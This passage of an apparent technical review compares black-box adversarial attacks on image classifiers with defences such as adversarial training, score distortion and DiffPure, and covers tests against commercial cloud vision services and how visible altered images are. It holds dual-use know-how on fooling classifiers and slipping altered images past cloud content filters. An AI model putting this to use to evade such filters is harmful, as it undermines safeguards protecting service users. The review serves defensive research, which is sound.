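The defence did not change accuracy and added about 15% to the time per answer. The main drawback for honest users is that the scores are distorted. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the other defences. A total of 0.58 means that 0.29 of the probability has moved between classes, so a true confidence of 0.90 might appear as 0.61. The average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after solving the problem.

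Javeri and colleagues also tested two versions of Square Attack that adapt to defences, using the transformer ViT-B/16. The more successful version fooled 30.1% of images under gradient confusion, 36.2% under Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% under AAA. Ordinary Square Attack fooled 33.8% under gradient confusion, more than either adaptive version, so 33.8% is the more cautious figure for that defence. One of the adaptive versions averages repeated answers, which can't help against gradient confusion because it always gives the same answer to the same image. The results therefore don't show how well gradient confusion would resist an attack designed for it.

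Because the label never changes, the defence also does nothing against label-only attacks such as RLGPA.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, takes more computation than ordinary training, and can lower accuracy on ordinary images. In tests by Song and colleagues, the hardened transformer they attacked classified 69.1% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 81.1% for the ordinary ViT-B.

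Its effect depends heavily on which changes the attacker may make:

| Attack | Allowed changes | Success on ordinary target | Success on hardened targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | Every pixel, by 4 brightness levels | 100% | 14.0–21.3% |
| RIBA | Every pixel, by 8 brightness levels | 100% | 18% |
| BruSLeAttack | 10 pixels, by any amount | 98.7% | 72.5–81.9% |
| GreedyPixel | Every pixel, by any amount | 100% | 82.7–93.2% |
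| RFPAR, transformers | A few hundred pixels, by any amount | 83.4% | 46.3% |
| RFPAR, convolutional networks | About 200 pixels, by any amount | 95.3% | 57.4% |

The first four rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last two for ImageNet. Wang and colleagues tested GreedyPixel and BruSLeAttack on the same three hardened networks.

Hardening works well against small dense changes. AutoAttack, which has full access to the target, succeeded on 14.2% to 21.8% of images on the hardened networks, and GreedyPixel did about as well. A black-box attack limited to such changes therefore has little room to improve.

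The protection is much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. The RIBA target was trained to resist changes of up to 8 brightness levels, while a sparse attack can move a value by more than 100. A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and a margin loss of 2. The loss has a slope of 1 for the 30 values in ten of the pixels and a slope of 0.01 for all the others. Moving every value by 8/255 in the best direction lowers the loss by about 1.9, so the dense attack fails. Moving only the 30 steep values by 0.5 lowers it by 15, so the sparse attack succeeds.

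BruSLeAttack provides the clearest evidence of this gap because it never changed more than ten pixels. GreedyPixel's unlimited results are less relevant to sparse attacks. Wang and colleagues let it run for all 20,000 queries even after it had succeeded, which is enough to visit every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image twice, so it may have changed most of the image.

Running every attack to the end also means that the GreedyPixel test can't show how hardening affects the number of queries. The other two attacks became more expensive:

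- RIBA's median rose from 50 queries to 414 and its average from 107 to 1,117.
- RFPAR's average rose from 995 queries to 1,452 on transformers and from 442 to 626 on convolutional networks.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training. RIBA's two targets have different architectures, and so do RFPAR's convolutional ones. Song and colleagues don't specify which RFPAR search they used on the hardened transformer, but it was probably the longer one, so the longer search on ViT-B is the fairer baseline. For the hardened convolutional network, they cite a study of how classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of images, so its training may not have been adversarial in the usual sense.

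RFPAR has also been described as nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the model. It reduced the hardened transformer's accuracy to 37.1%, compared with 34.6% for AutoAttack. But the full-access attacks made small changes to many pixels, which the network had been trained to resist, while RFPAR could set its chosen pixels to extreme colours. The similar accuracies therefore reflect the different changes each attack was allowed to make, as well as the attacks' strength.

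Another defence cleans each image before classifying it. With DiffPure, which uses an image generator to remove alterations, GreedyPixel's unlimited version succeeded on 36.2% of images, far fewer than on the hardened networks. Under the weak transfer attack DeCoW, however, the classifier mislabelled 8.7% of images without DiffPure and 16.2% with it, probably because the cleaning itself caused errors.

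### Tests on commercial services

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service returned at most ten labels per image, with scores that didn't add up to 1, so attacks designed for a full list of probabilities would not have worked without changes. Li, Ji and colleagues got altered images past the content filters of five major cloud companies and reported the weaknesses to them (*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, 2019).

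Tests of attacks that select pixels came later and were smaller. The BruSLeAttack test used only ten images, and Wang and colleagues showed only selected examples of GreedyPixel. In those examples, GreedyPixel lowered the correct label's score within 400 queries, so an attacker can make progress on a real service within the lower of the two query limits that Song and colleagues suggest. The companies may have changed their services since these tests.

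### How visible the attacks are

An attack on a real service may also fail because the service compresses the image or because a person notices the changes. Panebianco and colleagues tested both possibilities, along with automatic detection, on a classifier they ran themselves rather than a live service. They used each of four attacks to try to make the classifier label 150 pictures of cats as dogs. One was their own, ECLIPSE, which uses Grad-CAM on a surrogate to choose where to make changes. The surrogate reduced ECLIPSE's median number of queries from 9,880 to 8,125.

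| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Detector's score | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA with waves | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

JPEG compression, which many websites apply to every upload, was a strong defence although nobody designed it as one. Panebianco and colleagues report that 89% of ECLIPSE's images lost less than 0.3 in confidence, and in their conclusion they count all of these as still working. But the attack stops once the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so an image that then loses 0.3 may no longer be classified as a dog. The 18.7% that lost less than 0.05 is a safer measure of how many still worked.

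The detector checked individual images for unusual patterns of fine and coarse detail. It recognised Square Attack almost every time but did no better than chance against ECLIPSE.

The last column comes from a survey of 127 people, probably mostly students, who rated how altered each picture looked. More than half of the ratings for Square Attack and SimBA were "very much visible". People who had never heard of adversarial examples rated every kind of picture, including the unaltered ones, as more altered than other respondents did.

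Square Attack needed few queries but was easy to see and detect. ECLIPSE was harder to notice but used about 20 times the 400-query limit. The study didn't include sparse attacks, but in a separate survey by Wang and colleagues, none of BruSLeAttack's 50 CIFAR-10 images and only two of its 50 ImageNet images passed as unchanged. A human reviewer would probably notice such an image, but many services classify images without human review.
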